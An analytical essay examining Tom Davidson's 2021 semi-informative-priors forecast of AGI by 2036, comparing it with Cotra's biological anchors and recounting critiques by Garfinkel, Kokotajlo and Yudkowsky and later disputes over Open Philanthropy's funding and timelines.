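Someone could be sure that compute drives progress and still not know whether AGI was five years away or fifty, because estimates of the compute it would need varied so widely. Carey used published estimates of the brain's computing power to calculate how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for the first eighteen years of life. The results ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 FLOP), a spread of more than eleven orders of magnitude. Training AlphaGo Zero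 had already taken more compute than the lowest figure, while the highest was slightly more than Carey thought anyone could afford within ten years.

Giving more weight to compute can even be a reason to expect slower progress. Garfinkel (2019), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that people usually took OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner, but it could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero depended on using 300,000 times as much compute, progress would slow when developers' budgets stopped growing so fast, because they could not repeat that increase many times. Garfinkel reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in depth, so Davidson had access to this argument too.

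I think the criticism of the weights is weaker than the criticism of the spending forecast. Davidson could compare his spending figure with a trend and with a colleague's detailed estimate, but he had nothing similar to compare the weights with. A critic in March 2021 could still have asked him to adopt Cotra's spending path and to double compute's initial weight to 60%. Together these changes raise his central estimate to about 12%, which is within the range he published.

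### How much do his caveats excuse?

Davidson left out inside-view evidence, but that doesn't excuse the spending forecast. He counted past trends and future projections of the compute used in AI development as admissible evidence, so his rules allowed him to use the best available projection.

Davidson also published a range from 1% to 18%, and the high-end estimate used $100 billion of spending. A reader who preferred Cotra's figures could therefore find something close to them in the report. But Davidson called the high-end estimate "quite extreme" because it was aggressive about several inputs at once, so the table did not show the right probability for someone who disagreed with him only about spending.

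That reader could use the interactive tool that Tom Adamczewski had built for the report. Davidson strongly encouraged people to spend a few minutes entering their own inputs and weights, and he warned that the results depended on "many highly subjective judgment calls". The tool is a good defence against the charge that he hid his assumptions, but a weaker one against the charge that he chose one of them badly, since most readers of a forecast remember the central figure.

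He also warned about a different input, the growth of researcher-years. In a list of possible improvements, he wrote that his empirical forecasts needed better data, especially for this input. That was sensible in 2021, when his sources for researcher growth disagreed widely, but his assumption about that growth has held up better than his others.

He gave readers more useful guidance about which way other evidence pointed. He wrote that surveys of AI experts assigned higher probabilities to AGI in the coming decades than his report did, that Cotra's estimates were slightly higher too, and that anyone who trusted those sources should move towards them. Some economic models also supported higher probabilities, because they projected from long-run data that growth would speed up a great deal this century, although the steadiness of US growth over 150 years supported lower ones. A reader who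 followed this advice in 2021 could easily have ended up above 8%.

### What critics said at the time

People who commented on the forecast in 2021 mostly argued about things other than growth in training compute. In the forum discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader was still tempted to use Laplace's rule, which would have given a much higher probability. Another assumed that the number of people interested in AI timing is growing exponentially, and reasoned that most of them will therefore live shortly before AGI arrives, so anyone in the group should expect it fairly soon.

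In his reply to the first reader, Davidson recognized how much depended on forecasts of inputs. He said that if someone could rule out AGI until the end of 2028, his central estimate for 2036 would be about 4%, the top of his range would be 9%, and Laplace's rule would give about 10%. He added that he would not consider values as high as 9% reasonable without forecasts that researchers and compute would grow faster than their historical average. The discussion focused on the rule and its starting probability, and the cost of future training runs did not become an issue.

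Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a more relevant criticism, though he aimed it at Cotra's forecast. He recalls changing each setting in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. The setting that mattered most was the amount of compute that transformative AI would require. He has said that changing only that setting, to a distribution he finds reasonable, is enough to move the median to about 2030.

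So even a critic who used compute to forecast AI very soon needed to assume only a lower compute requirement, not faster growth in spending. The closest equivalent in Davidson's report is the lifetime anchor with a late start, which Davidson rejected as overconfident. If Davidson was too conservative in 2021, that rejection is a likelier reason than his spending forecast.

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on Cotra's forecast went further and rejected the whole method of using biological estimates of compute to predict when AI will arrive. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute, says he expected AI earlier than she did but offered few numbers. The main one was an even-odds bet on 2030, which he had made "not totally seriously". Years later he summarised his reply to Cotra: neither of them knew, her premises were clearly false, and if he had to name a direction, her timelines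 were too long.

This criticism was made at the time, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasters should have relied more on compute. When Kokotajlo described how he had got 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet, Yudkowsky replied that a method that could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well was probably reflecting people's intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. In Yudkowsky's view, correcting the spending forecast would have made a bad method look more precise without improving it.

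### How people used the 8%

Karnofsky used the 8% in 2021 to answer people who found the whole subject far-fetched, so the low spending forecast did little harm to his argument. A somewhat low estimate still serves that purpose, and a higher one would have strengthened his point. He covered Cotra's method in a separate essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, which was part of a series summarising hundreds of pages of technical reports on when transformative AI would arrive.

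His own figure of more than 10% by 2036 can't have come from Davidson, because he had already published it in 2016. He kept the same figure in 2021, when five of the twenty years had passed, which implied a chance per year about a third higher. That was a modest increase after AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and OpenAI's report on compute. If the foundation's leaders reacted too slowly to the growth of AI, his unchanged figure is better evidence of that than the 8%.

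In December 2025, Yudkowsky charged that long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, based partly on what staff members had told him. He recalled them saying that Cotra's timelines, and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, represented the foundation's view. They had told him to expect decisions about his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to rest on roughly those views. He asked whether anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

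Karnofsky replied with a link to a post that he said best described his thinking about timelines in November 2021 and, broadly, for several years before. His published figures from 2021 give about even odds by 2060, so his median was later than the thirty years Yudkowsky complained about. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the timelines of at least one of the foundation's leaders.

But comparing medians exaggerates the disagreement. Cotra's median was about 2050 and Kokotajlo's was about 2030, a gap of roughly seven orders of magnitude of effective compute at the growth rates she assumed. Effective compute has since grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace the same difference in required compute amounts to only about seven years. A median also doesn't show the chance of early arrival, which matters most to someone deciding whether to prepare now. Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of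 transformative AI by 2031, so a funder could accept her median and still spend most of its money on the possibility that it would come much sooner.

Some people who knew the foundation's work said this had happened. One of them wrote that many staff believed their work could do more good if timelines were short and the risk was high, and so gave extra attention to those cases. The same person thought Yudkowsky's comparison with a sinking ship was unfair, because for it to fit, the well-dressed expert would also have to be one of the main people acting as if the ship might sink sooner. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and said he would have no objection if the foundation had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. He argued that tolerating other views inside an organisation is different from giving the people who hold them control over money and publicity.

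He had made the same charge against the effective altruism community in Oxford. In reply, someone who had run an exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, reported the year by which each of eight people thought AGI was as likely as not. The answers were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight expected AGI within twenty years, well before Cotra's median. The exercise shows that much shorter timelines were common among people who thought about the subject before 2021. It doesn't answer the question about funding, because these people weren't making Open Philanthropy's grants.

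One participant noted that Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, had predicted $1 billion training runs for 2025, while superforecasters predicted two years later that even in 2050 the largest run would cost only $300 million. Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters, or the institutions behind them, might have sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear longer timelines. The participant answered that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have given spending figures closer to Cotra's, and that the simpler explanation was that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

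Davidson's forecast fits that explanation. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster in 2022 gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition similar to Davidson's. Davidson's outside view had given it a 13% chance by 2060, without using any information about what AI systems could do.

In the parts of the dispute described here, nobody traced a grant to the 8% estimate, but participants did discuss how quickly Davidson's work changed. Open Philanthropy published his later, compute-based model in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Yudkowsky's critics cited it as evidence that the foundation had taken shorter timelines seriously before ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on the model confirmed that Davidson had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021, nine months after he published the prior.
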